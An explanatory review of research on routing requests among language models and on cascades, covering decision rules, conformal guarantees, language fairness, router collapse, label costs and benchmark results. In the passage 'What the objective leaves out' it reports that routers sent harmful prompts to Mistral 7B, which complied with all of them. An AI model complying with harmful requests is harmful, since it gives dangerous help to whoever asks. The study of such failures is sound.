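Dekoninck and colleagues showed that routers and cascades solve the same problem with different information. For a request *x*, let *qᵢ(x)* be the estimated quality of model *i*'s answer and *cᵢ(x)* its estimated cost. The best router for a given budget picks the model with the highest value of:

qᵢ(x) − λ × cᵢ(x)

Here λ is the minimum quality gain required per unit of cost. The system uses past data to set λ so that average spending meets the budget, and breaks ties at random when needed to match the budget exactly.

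A cascade makes this choice again after every answer, choosing among sequences of models. After the small model answers, the system can stop, run the medium model, or plan to run the medium model and then the large one. The cost of a sequence is the sum of its models' costs, and its quality is the expected quality of the best answer in it.

Suppose the small model has given a long answer with 30% confidence. The system now estimates the quality of this answer at 0.3 and of the large model's at 0.6. Their costs are 1 and 2. If λ is 0.1, stopping is worth 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 and continuing is worth 0.6 − 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, so the system escalates the request. If λ is 1, the values are −0.7 and −2.4, so it stops.

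The usual fixed threshold applies Chow's rule to the latest answer alone, using an estimate in place of a known probability. Dekoninck and colleagues proved that, apart from minor technical assumptions, this rule is optimal only under three conditions. Each model must cost the same on every request, the expected quality of the later models must not depend on the request, and a sequence of models must be exactly as good as its last model. Long documents violate the first condition, and problems that are hard for every model violate the second.

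They also removed the fixed order in a method they call cascade routing, which lets the system start with any model, skip some, and choose again after each answer. They tested it on recorded answers from eleven models, adding artificial errors to the estimates. With small errors, cascade routing averaged 87.2% across budgets, the threshold cascade 84.5% and the router 83.3%. With large errors, cascade routing averaged 74.4%, the router 72.7%, simply mixing models 70.5% and the threshold cascade 69.8%. With realistic estimates based on token probabilities, cascade routing beat the other methods by at most 1.2 points. Better decision rules add little when the estimates are poor, and a cascade is worthwhile only if the small model's answer reveals much more than the request alone.

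### Promising an error rate

A threshold of 0.8 on a confidence score does not mean that 80% of accepted answers are right. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) instead uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to set the threshold from a chosen error rate α. The company first collects at least 200 questions with known answers. The small model answers each question 16 times, and each possible answer gets a score of 1 minus its share of the 16 samples. The threshold is set so that the correct answer's score is at or below it on slightly more than a fraction 1 − α of the questions.

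For a new question, the system keeps every answer that scores at or below the threshold. If exactly one answer remains, the cascade accepts it; otherwise, it escalates the question. Suppose the 16 samples contain A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. The scores are 0.375 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.94 for the others. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only A, so the cascade accepts it. A threshold of 0.8 keeps A and B, so the question escalates. A smaller α makes the guarantee stricter and raises the threshold, so more questions escalate.

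If new questions come from the same source as the collected ones, a model's set omits the correct answer at most a share α of the time. For a cascade of *K* models, the errors can add up:

chance of accepting a wrong answer ≤ K × α

A company using two models would need to set α to 2.5% to guarantee that the answer set omits the correct answer on at most 5% of questions. This worst-case bound may be pessimistic. With α at 10% and two Llama models, the set omitted the correct answer on at most 13% of questions in any of eight benchmarks, well under the guaranteed maximum of 20%.

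The promise can make the cascade more expensive than the large model alone. In these tests the large model cost 2.7 times as much as the small one, so by the formula above the small model had to keep at least 37% of questions for the cascade to save money. At α = 10% it kept 95.6% of an English reading test, 31.3% of MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and none of GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. On MMLU the cascade cost 2.86 units and got 75.1% right, while the large model alone cost 2.70 and got 74.8%. Both models answered each question 16 times in this comparison. If every sample from a given model has the same price, 16 answers from the small model would cost nearly six times as much as one from the large model.

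The bound covers only accepted answers. If the last model's set still contains several answers, the cascade returns the most frequent one without any guarantee, so a system could satisfy the bound by escalating every question to a model that is often wrong. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers.

In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided the permitted errors among the models. If a model accepts 10 of 100 requests and gets two wrong, its own error rate is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the error rate of the whole system. The system's error rate is the sum of these contributions, so the company can see which model exceeds its share. If any model fails a check on fresh data, the company does not deploy the cascade and uses a backup policy chosen in advance. The main comparison allowed wrong answers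 to be accepted on up to 45% of all requests, a limit that would worry most customers. With that limit, all three models passed on three benchmarks.

Both guarantees are averages over all requests, so an overall error rate of 5% could mean 3% for the four fifths of requests in English and 13% for the rest.

### Which languages escalate

A single confidence threshold can treat languages very differently. When Hossen and colleagues pooled the four languages and escalated the least confident half of the reading questions, the Qwen3 cascade escalated 28% of the English questions and 55 to 59% of those in each other language. They compared this with a quota that escalates half of the requests in every language. These are the averages over all nine combinations of task and model family:

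| Language | Share escalated, shared threshold | Accuracy, shared threshold | Accuracy, equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

By this measure, English speakers lose about 1.4 points of accuracy compared with equal quotas, but they still get the most accurate answers. The small Qwen3 model had answered 72% of the English reading questions correctly on its own, against 39 to 43% in the other languages, so there was good reason to escalate fewer of them. Speakers of the other languages do more of the extra waiting, because their requests are escalated more often and an escalated request has to go through both models. The pattern varied across the nine combinations, with Bangla having the lowest escalation rate in three and Urdu in one.

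Equal quotas had little effect on overall accuracy, with no statistically clear difference in seven of the nine combinations. But they did not consistently make the results more equal. In the Qwen3 reading test, they lowered accuracy in the worst-served language from 58.1% to 56.3%.

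## What learned routers are trained to optimise

Most learned routers pick the model with the highest value of some version of the score that Dekoninck and colleagues derived for routers and cascades:

score of a model = predicted quality − λ × predicted cost

*Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2025) writes the rule as expected loss plus λ times cost and proves that, under a mild technical condition, it remains the best rule for a given average budget when the model pool changes. The proof assumes that the true expected losses are known. In practice, a router has to estimate them, and usually the cost as well, because the length of an answer is unknown until a model has written it.

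### What the weight does

If quality is the chance of a right answer in percentage points and cost is in cents, a λ of 2 means that each extra cent must raise that chance by at least 2 points. This suits a company that values a right answer at 50 cents.

Suppose a pool has three models, and 1,000 requests fall into three groups. These are invented chances of a right answer:

| Requests | Small model, 1 cent | Medium model, 4 cents | Large model, 10 cents |
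|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| 300 middling | 60% | 85% | 90% |
| 200 hard | 20% | 35% | 80% |

With λ at 2, the three models score 58, 77 and 70 on a middling request, so the medium model gets it. On a hard request they score 18, 27 and 60, and the large model gets it. Lowering λ step by step traces the quality-cost curve:

| λ | Easy | Middling | Hard | Total cost | Right answers |
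|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | small | small | small | $10 | 695 |
| 7 | small | medium | small | $19 | 770 |
| 2 | small | medium | large | $37 | 890 |
| 0.75 | small | large | large | $55 | 905 |
| 0.4 | medium | large | large | $70 | 915 |
| 0 | large | large | large | $100 | 920 |

The first $27 of extra spending adds 195 correct answers, while the last $30 adds five. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that a random mix of the two models nearest in price is often hard to beat. Here, sending a random 90% of requests to the medium model and the rest to the small one would also cost $37 and get about 799 right. At that price, the router therefore adds about 91 correct answers over the random mix.

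Askin, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Federate the Router* that predicting quality and cost separately lets each customer choose a λ when using the router, without retraining it. A router trained to name the best model for one fixed λ lacks this flexibility.

### Four ways to predict quality

Suppose a customer writes, "You charged me twice in November. How much do I get back if I had a 20% discount?" Most routers first pass the text through an encoder, a small model that turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

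A nearest-neighbour router finds the past requests with the closest embeddings and averages each model's results on them. If the small model got 44 of the 50 closest requests right and the large model got 47, the router predicts accuracies of 88% and 94%. At λ = 2, a 6-point improvement does not justify 9 extra cents, so the small model gets the request. To add a model, the company runs it on the stored requests. Jitkrittum and colleagues reduce that work by grouping requests into clusters and using a small labelled set to measure the new model's error rate in each cluster. Their router could then choose among more than 30 models it had not seen in training.

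Matrix factorisation comes from recommendation systems, which use it to predict how a viewer would rate a film. It places models and requests on the same hidden scales. Suppose there are two, roughly conversation and arithmetic, and the refund question needs 0.5 of the first and 2 of the second. A small model with strengths of 1 and 0.2 scores 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9, and a large one with 1.2 and 1 scores 2.6. A standard function, σ, converts the difference into a probability:

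chance that the large model's answer is better = σ(2.6 − 0.9) ≈ 85%

The scales in a real router have no names, and there are many more of them. A new model has no position on these scales until someone collects results for it and trains the router further.

In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) used this method to choose between a strong model and a weak one. Their router picks the strong model if its chance of winning reaches a threshold, which serves the same purpose as λ. They also trained a small classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018. It takes the words themselves as input, so it could learn that "how much" next to "discount" signals a calculation, but it has many more parameters to fit. Askin and colleagues instead feed a fixed embedding into a small network with a separate output layer for each model, so adding a model requires training at least a new output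 layer on that model's results.

The fourth design uses a language model as the router. Ong and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to read the request and output its verdict as the next token. The router in *Router-R1* (2025) can call one model, read the answer and then call another, which makes it partly a cascade. It makes more calls on questions that need several linked facts. This kind of router can learn about a new model from a written description in its prompt.

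Ong and colleagues estimated that running these routers costs $3 to $39 per million requests, at most 0.4% of the cost of generating the answers with GPT-4. The choice of design may matter less than the variety of designs suggests. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared methods on RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers from 11 models. When cost was given a moderate weight, the four best methods, led by a simple clustering router, scored nearly the same (0.326 to 0.333).

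### What the labels reward

All these designs learn from records of how well models handled past requests, so developers have to decide how to measure success. Ong and colleagues relied mainly on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. After cleaning, they had 65,000 comparisons among 64 models, too few to compare most pairs directly. They therefore sorted the models into ten tiers, counting those in the top two tiers as strong and those in the third as weak. Votes show which answers people like, but a voter who doesn't check the arithmetic may prefer an answer that confidently states the wrong refund amount to a hesitant one that gets it right.

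To compare routers, Ong and colleagues measured the share of requests that must go to the strong model to recover half of the quality gap between the weak and strong models. If the weak model scores 60 and the strong one 80, the target is 70, and a random router must send about 50% of requests to the strong model to reach it. Their strong model was GPT-4 and their weak model was Mixtral 8x7B. One of their benchmarks, MT Bench, consists of 160 open-ended questions that a model grades.

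| Router | MT Bench, votes only | MT Bench, votes and GPT-4 judgments | MMLU, votes only | MMLU, votes and graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49% | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| Past votes weighted by similarity | 38% | 23% | 56% | 35% |
| Matrix factorisation | 25% | 13% | 45% | 35% |
| BERT classifier | 78% | 20% | 49% | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 32% | 49% | 35% |

Routers trained only on votes learned little about exam questions. Adding about 1,500 graded MMLU questions, less than 2% of the training data, clearly helped. The GPT-4 judgments covered about 120,000 comparisons and cost around $700. Ong and colleagues attribute the differences in router performance to how closely the training requests resemble the test requests.

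The largest saving Ong and colleagues report, a factor of 3.66 on MT Bench, is the random router's 49% divided by 13.4%. This is the saving for getting halfway to GPT-4, not for matching it. The routers transferred to other models without retraining. With Llama 3.1 70B and 8B, the matrix factorisation router needed to send 26% of calls to the larger model. With Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet, it needed to send 32%.

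Graded correctness is a clearer signal than votes, but it requires a known answer and gives full marks to a correct reply even if its tone is insulting. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, can score any text. Zooter, a router from 2023, was trained on such scores, and Ong and colleagues warn that the reward model's biases can carry over to the router. Hybrid LLM used BARTScore, an automatic measure of text quality, to train a BERT router that chooses between a small and a large model. According to *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026), Hybrid LLM made up to 40% fewer calls to the large model with no loss of quality. Ong and colleagues note that it was evaluated on held-out requests from the dataset used for training, so the evaluation did not show whether the router works on other kinds of request.

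Training on live user behaviour exposes a router to the requests a product actually receives. OpenAI, for example, has trained ChatGPT's router partly on when users switch models. But logs usually record only the chosen model's answer, so a router that never sends refund questions to the small model cannot learn that the small model would have handled them. Logs also show no sign of a problem when a customer accepts a wrong refund. Because each company's log is small, Askin and colleagues let companies train a shared router without exchanging their requests. On three benchmarks, the shared router did better than routers trained on one company's data.

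### Collapse onto one model

A trained router can end up sending almost every request to the same model. In *When Routing Collapses*, Lai and Ye (2026) used RouterBench to test routers that choose the model with the highest predicted quality under a price limit for each request. As the limit rose, the routers sent nearly 100% of requests to GPT-4. An oracle that picks the cheapest of the best-performing models for each request used GPT-4 for fewer than 20%. The collapse also occurred when Lai and Ye trained and tested the routers on the same requests, so unfamiliar requests cannot be the whole explanation.

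The best two models did equally well on 94.9% of the requests, and the oracle breaks such ties in favour of the cheaper model. Predicted scores almost never tie exactly, so a router that predicts 0.801 for GPT-4 and 0.800 for a cheap model chooses GPT-4. However, random errors should sometimes favour the cheap model, so near-ties alone do not explain why one model is nearly always chosen. A router that can barely tell requests apart will predict a score close to each model's average, so it will usually choose the strongest model, which has the highest average. A later version of the paper, retitled *When LLM Routers Overpay*, attributes the pattern to a combination of near-ties and a lasting preference for costly models.

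Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, show that a perfectly calibrated router can still save little. Suppose a small model is right 90% of the time and a large one 99%. A router that predicts these figures for every request is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot identify which requests the small model will get wrong. To average 98%, it must send 89% of requests to the large model. Even if the large model costs 25 times as much, this saves about 11% compared with using the large model for every request.

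Lai and Ye's remedy is to train the router on the order of the models. Model *i* should rank above model *j* if it does better, or if it does equally well for less money. With *s* for the router's scores, the loss for each such pair is:

log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

This loss shrinks as the router favours the better choice more strongly. In the first version of the paper, the resulting router matched GPT-4's quality at 77% of its cost, compared with 94% for the best earlier router. The later version reports a smaller gain of 8.6% on RouterBench.

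Routers can also collapse to the cheapest model. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) trained routers to pick a model tier, using data in which the smallest model was the right label for 79.3% of requests. Always choosing that model was therefore 79.3% accurate, and the routers learned to do almost that. Removing most of the information about the request left their accuracy unchanged. On a set of medical exam questions, the router got 39.2% right, while an oracle would have got about 83%.

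### Learning the topic instead of the difficulty

The refund question may also be wrongly sent to the small model because its closest neighbours may all be billing questions that needed no arithmetic. The small model's good record on those questions is weak evidence that it can answer this one. Routers also commonly make the opposite mistake of sending easy questions to the strong model. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) gave the RouteLLM routers simple tasks that the weak model could do as well as the strong one. The matrix factorisation router still sent all the simple arithmetic and 99.8% of the easy programming problems to GPT-4o, apparently because it had learned to treat mathematics and code as hard subjects.

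*Beyond Query Memorization* (Lv and Sun, 2026) calls this reliance on surface wording a memorisation trap. Its router, DecoR, first has a small language model describe each request by the skills it needs, the field of knowledge and a difficulty level from 0 to 3. The refund question might become "compare records, calculate a percentage; billing; level 1". DecoR then looks for past requests with similar descriptions and lowers the match score of any that were easier. A second small model discards poor matches, and the router compares the models' average quality and cost on the rest. If nothing matches, the request goes to a strong default model. Adding a model requires new log entries but no retraining.

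Lv and Sun tested the routers on tasks like those in their training data and on new tasks. Scores are averages out of 100, and costs are multiples of the cheapest model's.

| System | Familiar tasks, score | Cost | New tasks, score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 84.2 | 4.4 | 82.5 | 4.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.6 | 2.0 | 81.5 | 1.4 |
| EmbedLLM, which learns an embedding for each model | 86.8 | 4.2 | 83.7 | 5.4 |
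| DecoR, DeepSeek-V3.1 as default | 89.4 | 2.1 | 86.5 | 5.0 |
| DecoR, gpt-oss-120b as default | 89.1 | 1.9 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 89.7 | 5.2 | 87.6 | 7.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b alone | 88.7 | 2.7 | 85.0 | 3.8 |

On familiar tasks, DecoR beat nearest neighbours by almost three points at about the same cost. On new tasks, much of its advantage depended on the default model. With gpt-oss-120b as the default, DecoR cost less than EmbedLLM but scored no higher, and it scored lower than gpt-oss-120b alone. Much of DecoR's robustness seems to come from recognising unfamiliar requests and sending them to a strong model, much as older reject-option systems did.

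### The price of the labels

Collecting labels means running several models on the same requests before the router has saved anything. Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, calculate when a router recovers that expense:

break-even number of requests = cost of collecting labels ÷ saving per request

Running the three models from the earlier example on 10,000 past requests would cost 15 cents per request, or $1,500 in total. If the router then matched the large model's quality at 7 cents a request instead of 10, it would break even after 50,000 requests. This counts only the model calls. Paying people to judge the answers or replacing a model in the pool would raise the break-even point.

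Lai and colleagues compared ten earlier routers with the best fixed model on each of four benchmarks. The first conventional router to break even did so after 11,500 requests on one benchmark and 11.6 million on another. On a benchmark of questions about images, seven of the ten routers never broke even, because they could not match the best fixed model's quality for less money. BaRP, a router that learned from live feedback, needed between 114,000 and 45 million requests to break even, partly because Lai and colleagues counted the cost of every answer it learned from.

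SaveRouter runs only some of the models on each training request. It favours models that look promising or have little data so far, and applies the results to similar requests. With 33 to 41% of the labels, it broke even 1.9 to 9.5 times sooner than the quickest conventional router to do so. Choosing the models at random broke even sooner in one test, after 3,800 requests instead of 5,300, but the resulting router cost more over a million requests. How many labels to collect, and which ones, therefore depends on how long the company expects to keep the router.

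### What the objective leaves out

The quality measure in the score usually doesn't account for whether a model should have refused. Kassem and colleagues sent 50 harmful prompts through RouteLLM's routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mistral 7B as the weak one. The matrix factorisation router sent 4% of them to GPT-4o, the BERT router 8% and the Llama router 48%. Mistral complied with all of them, while GPT-4o refused every plainly worded prompt. The routers may have chosen this way because users tend to vote for a weak model that complies over a strong one that refuses. The models are old and the sample is small, but nothing in the objective would have discouraged this result.

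An average can hide rare, severe errors. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a small model that is right 99% of the time but gets every question about drug interactions wrong. If the large model is always right, sending everything to the small one meets a target of 99% of the large model's quality. Setting a minimum quality for each group of requests would prevent this, but only for groups the company has thought of and measures. For groups where a mistake could injure someone, Elbakoury and colleagues recommend a fixed rule that sends every request to the large model.

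Some recent routers include constraints beyond average quality, and some are built specifically to move risky requests to a different model. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (2026) cites one router with guarantees on safety, one on service levels and one on user satisfaction. But a guarantee about average satisfaction would not protect people asking about drug interactions.

The usual objective also scores each request separately. If the customer follows the refund question with "And in December?", the new message looks easy but needs the same calculation. A router that reads only that message may switch to the small model, which then has to read the conversation without the discount for cached text and may apply the 20% differently. Grading only the December answer would miss any contradiction with the earlier one. Cloudflare avoids the switch by staying with one model during a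 conversation, but this means choosing the model for the whole conversation based on the first message.

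## How much routing gains when it is measured

Researchers can test a router without putting it into a product. They run every model in a pool once on every question, grade the answers and store the results. They then score a router by looking up how the model it picked did on each question. Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024) released more than 405,000 such results in *RouterBench* because routing research had no standard test. Other groups have since built collections with newer models.

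### What to compare a router with

The earlier example had 1,000 requests and three models, at 1, 4 and 10 cents per request. These are the usual comparisons for its router:

| Method | Cost | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the three models | $50 | 808 |
| Best fixed model (the large one) | $100 | 920 |
| Router, λ = 2 | $37 | 890 |
| Router, λ = 0.4 | $70 | 915 |

At λ = 2, the router is cheaper and more accurate than random choice, a weak baseline. Compared with the best fixed model, it is 63% cheaper but gets 30 fewer requests right. To show all such trade-offs at once, researchers often plot the router's quality-cost curve on the same chart as the single models. A point is on the Pareto frontier if no other point is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

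The table leaves out the oracle because the example does not specify how the models' errors overlap. If the smaller models are right only where the large one is also right, the oracle gets 920 requests right. If the errors are independent within each group of requests, it gets about 977 right. But the large model is the most likely to be right in each of the three groups, so a router that chooses by group alone averages at most 920 right answers in either case.

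### The results from LLMRouterBench

For *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected about 400,000 results from 33 models on 21 datasets and used them to compare ten routing methods. One test ignored cost and used 20 open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and different strengths. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder solved more of the short programming tasks in one dataset than Qwen3-8B did (76% against 55%), but fewer of the problems in a mathematics set (65% against 94%).

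Four of the five routers in this test scored about the same. One of them, Avengers, only groups similar questions and needs no neural network training. All four scored close to a simple rule that sends each dataset to the model that does best on it. Using much weaker encoders also made little difference. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the gain may come from telling apart broad subjects such as mathematics and code.

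The other test used 13 flagship models from 2025, with their prices, on ten datasets. It had two main measures:

accuracy gain = accuracy of the router's most accurate setting ÷ accuracy of the best fixed model − 1
cost saving = 1 − cost of the cheapest setting that matches the best fixed model's accuracy ÷ cost of that model

The router in the example above would score zero on both measures, because it reaches 920 right answers only when it sends everything to the large model. Saving $30 while getting five fewer answers right does not raise the score on either measure.

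GPT-5 was the best fixed model, with an average accuracy of 65.6%. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate, or about 2.6 percentage points, and cost up to 31.7% less. That saving is far below the 98.3% that FrugalGPT achieved in one test on headlines.

Recognising the type of task could explain all the accuracy gain. Based on the published scores, average accuracy would have been 68.8% if each dataset had gone to its most accurate model, a gain of 4.9%. More than half of that gain comes from SWE-Bench, where GPT-5 fixed 15.8% of the software issues while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each fixed 34.6%.

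Several routers did not beat GPT-5. Hybrid LLM and FrugalGPT chose only between GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B in this test, and they struggled to save money without losing accuracy. The commercial router from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, scored 24.7% below GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was in its pool. OpenRouter sets that pool itself, so the result does not show how its router would do with the same 13 models as the others.

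When only a few models can answer a question correctly, routers often fail to pick one of them. Li and colleagues call this a model-recall failure. In the test with 20 small models, at most three models were right on 410 questions, or 11.9% of the test set. Avengers picked a correct model on 24.6% of these questions and EmbedLLM on 23.2%. Random choice would have picked a correct model at most 15% of the time, so the routers had learned something. Li and colleagues see these questions as the main opportunity for better routers. However, a model that is right when almost all the others are wrong may have a rare skill or may have guessed well, and one recorded answer per question isn't enough to tell which.

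They also found that adding more models to the pool brought diminishing returns. Even the oracle did better with a small set of the most accurate models than with a random set of the same size.

### Why LLMRouter reports a larger gain

*LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned routers did 14.6% better than the strongest fixed model. The comparison used 4,767 test items and 18 models across a broad range of prices. Besides ordinary questions, the items included long conversations, images and video, time series, and open-ended requests graded against a particular user's tastes.

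Both studies found that good routers can beat the best fixed model, but by different margins, probably in part because their pools of models differed. In Li and colleagues' flagship test, GPT-5 was first or tied for first on seven of the ten datasets, so a router could add little. Feng and colleagues found that always using their largest model cost the most and gave only mediocre results, while smaller models answered many of the questions it got wrong.

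The baseline may also matter. Li and colleagues chose theirs after seeing all the results, picking the model with the highest average accuracy, which is the hardest single model to beat. Feng and colleagues describe their gain relative to the largest model, which may not be the most accurate. If a mid-sized model did better on average, a customer could get part of the 14.6% gain by switching to it, without a router.

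The tasks and the scoring differ too. A pool tested on both video and long conversations is more likely to contain models with obvious strengths than one tested mostly on text questions. Feng and colleagues also include cost in the router's objective, so a router can score higher by being cheaper without being more accurate. They found that no router was best everywhere, and that simpler designs ranked higher when cost mattered more.

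Neither percentage applies to another company's pool of models. A company with one dominant model should expect a figure closer to the smaller one. A company whose largest model is mediocre on the company's own requests should first check whether another model does better.

### Ranking routers together with their pools

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RouterArena*, built a public leaderboard with about 8,400 questions in 44 subject categories. Their main score combines accuracy *A* with a cost score *C*. If *c* is the cost in dollars of 1,000 questions, then:

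C = (log₂ 200 − log₂ c) ÷ (log₂ 200 − log₂ 0.0044)
score = 1.1 × A × C ÷ (0.1 × A + C)

The two constants are the costs of an extremely expensive model and a very cheap one. Each doubling of the cost lowers *C* by the same amount. A router with 70% accuracy at $10 per 1,000 questions scores 61.6 out of 100, and one with 66% accuracy at 50 cents scores 64.9. The second router therefore ranks higher, although a company that loses $1 on every wrong answer would prefer the first.

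The initial leaderboard treated GPT-5, which had a built-in router, as one of the entries:

| Router | Score |
|---|---|
| MIRT-BERT (academic) | 67.3 |
| Azure Model Router (Microsoft) | 66.4 |
| CARROT (academic) | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 62.7 |
| Not Diamond (commercial) | 59.4 |
| RouteLLM (academic) | 58.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.8 |

Lu and colleagues attribute GPT-5's position to its cost, which was high because it could use only OpenAI's models. Li and colleagues object that the routers on this leaderboard choose from different pools of models, so a high score may reflect a good pool rather than good routing. The objection is fair for someone designing a router, but it matters less to a customer buying a complete service, who gets the pool as well.

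### The routing plateau

The ranking looks quite different when routers choose from the same pool of models. *The Routing Plateau* compared 21 methods on five benchmarks, and on each benchmark every method had the same models and questions. Nearest neighbours, last in the table above, was within 0.4 points of the best method on every benchmark, while MIRT was near the bottom.

When cost was ignored, the top five methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, but the best router on each benchmark was still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. The leading routers often picked different models, on up to 70% of questions for some pairs. In those cases, each router's pick was better about as often as the other's, so their average scores were nearly the same.

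Questions that few models get right made up 8.5 to 43% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, but accounted for 53 to 81% of the gap to the oracle. On these questions the routers still mostly chose whichever models were strongest overall, the same tendency that caused the collapse onto GPT-4 described earlier.

The researchers increased the training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000 and trained a larger encoder specifically for routing. These changes improved eight routers by only 1.24 points on average, leaving them 13.3 points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbour method that used the larger dataset and encoder, but without the routing-specific training, matched their average of 69.4%. The researchers suggest giving routers evidence from a model's attempt at the question, such as part of its answer, which would make a router more like a cascade.

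### Why a router cannot reach the oracle

Suppose two models each have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions, so the oracle scores 96%. A router scores 80% however it chooses between them, because neither model is better than the other on any kind of question, so the 16-point gap doesn't measure the router's quality.

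Two attempts by a single model, with a perfect grader, also give 96% if the model's errors vary randomly from one attempt to the next. A cascade could reach that figure when it has a reliable way to test answers, such as running code, and it would need a second answer on 20% of the questions. A router can't use such a test because it has to choose a model before it sees any answer.

A larger pool of models widens the illusory gap between the oracle and the best possible router. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026; first titled *How much of the routing gap is real?*) gives the example of ten models that are each right 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the oracle scores 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, while the best possible router scores 10%.

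If *pₘ* is the chance that model *m* answers a particular question correctly, Chen's two limits for that question are:

best possible router = the largest pₘ
oracle, if errors are independent = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

The difference between these limits is the part of the gap that comes from getting several tries. The rest is the difference between an actual router and one that knows every *pₘ* exactly, which is still an unrealistic standard.

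### How much of the gap is luck

Chen estimated the first part from 11 open models that each answered every question 30 times. Under independence, it averaged 0.4 points on school mathematics problems, 3.5 on harder mathematics and 5.1 on very difficult science questions. These averages are much smaller than the 16 points in the example, partly because the models ran with little randomness and so tended to repeat their answers.

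*The Routing Plateau* includes a similar check that grades each model by the majority of ten answers instead of a single one. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, leaving about 93% of its lead over the best router. Most of the gap on that benchmark is therefore repeatable.

Chance accounted for much more of the gap in another test. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) used 240 geometry problems, with 16 answers to each from every member of the pool. A member covered a problem if at least 10% of its answers, or two of the 16, were right. The oracle covered 11.3 percentage points more of the problems than the best fixed member. Randomly reassigning the answers to each problem among the members, which removes any real difference between them, still produced an average gap of 9.6 points. With so low a threshold, one lucky answer can change whether a member covers a problem.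 But the test would also have missed a real gap of about 5 points half the time.

Random variation in results also makes routers harder to train. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reports that, for agents that use websites, the cases a router most needs to learn from are those whose results flip between identical runs.

### Repeatable errors that the request does not reveal

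A repeatable difference between models may still be impossible to predict. Suppose a model always picks B when it does not know the answer to a multiple-choice question. It gets the same result on every run, but a router cannot predict from the question whether B is correct. Taking the majority of ten answers does not remove this luck.

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, therefore distinguish what an oracle could gain from what the best possible router could gain from the request alone. They compared eight small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks:

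| Benchmark | Best fixed model | Oracle | Gain of the best router, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.3% | 97.0% | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 65.7% | 93.7% | 2.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66.0% | 86.0% | 1.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.7% | 91.3% | 2.3 |

The best router closed between 7.5% and 14.4% of the gap to the oracle, which is correct whenever at least one model is. Some of the oracle's lead probably comes from lucky guesses. If eight models guessed independently among four options, the oracle would score 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%, which is close to its actual score on MMLU. The real models do better than guessing and their errors overlap, so this comparison shows only how high an oracle can score when no model knows much.

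The benchmarks had only 200 or 300 questions each. After allowing for having picked the best of several candidates, Shihab and colleagues could not rule out that their main routers gained nothing over the best fixed model, or that they gained 12 to 21 points. When a router fails to close the gap, the request may still contain the necessary information, and a better router might find it.

### Errors in the grading

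Mistakes in grading can make the benefit of a stronger model look larger or smaller than it is. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* tested four Gemma 4 models on 51,689 questions, with one of the four also acting as the judge. For two sets of exam questions, the researchers compared the judge's marks with an answer key. This table gives the improvement from using the largest model instead of the smallest:

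| Questions | According to the judge | According to the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.9 points | 28.9 points |
| MedQA (medicine) | 50.7 points | 40.4 points |

On the medical questions, the judge often accepted answers from the larger models that were confident and well written but ended with the wrong letter. On MMLU, it marked down many answers with the right letter. Length limits cut off 65% of the MMLU answers and 57% of the medical ones, sometimes before the model stated its choice. The researchers conclude that existing estimates of routing's potential gains are substantially too high, but their own MMLU figures suggest the opposite. Their study does not test whether different models' errors are independent, so it cannot measure the 80%-to-96% effect.

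### What a fixed table can recover

Some of the gap is easy to recover. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 294 questions covering seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran the test twice with the same settings and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right both times.

| Rule for choosing a model | Right answers out of 294 |
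|---|---|
| Best fixed model | 245 |
| Best model for each language | 248 |
| Best model for each type of task | 266 |
| Best model for each combination of the two | 268 |
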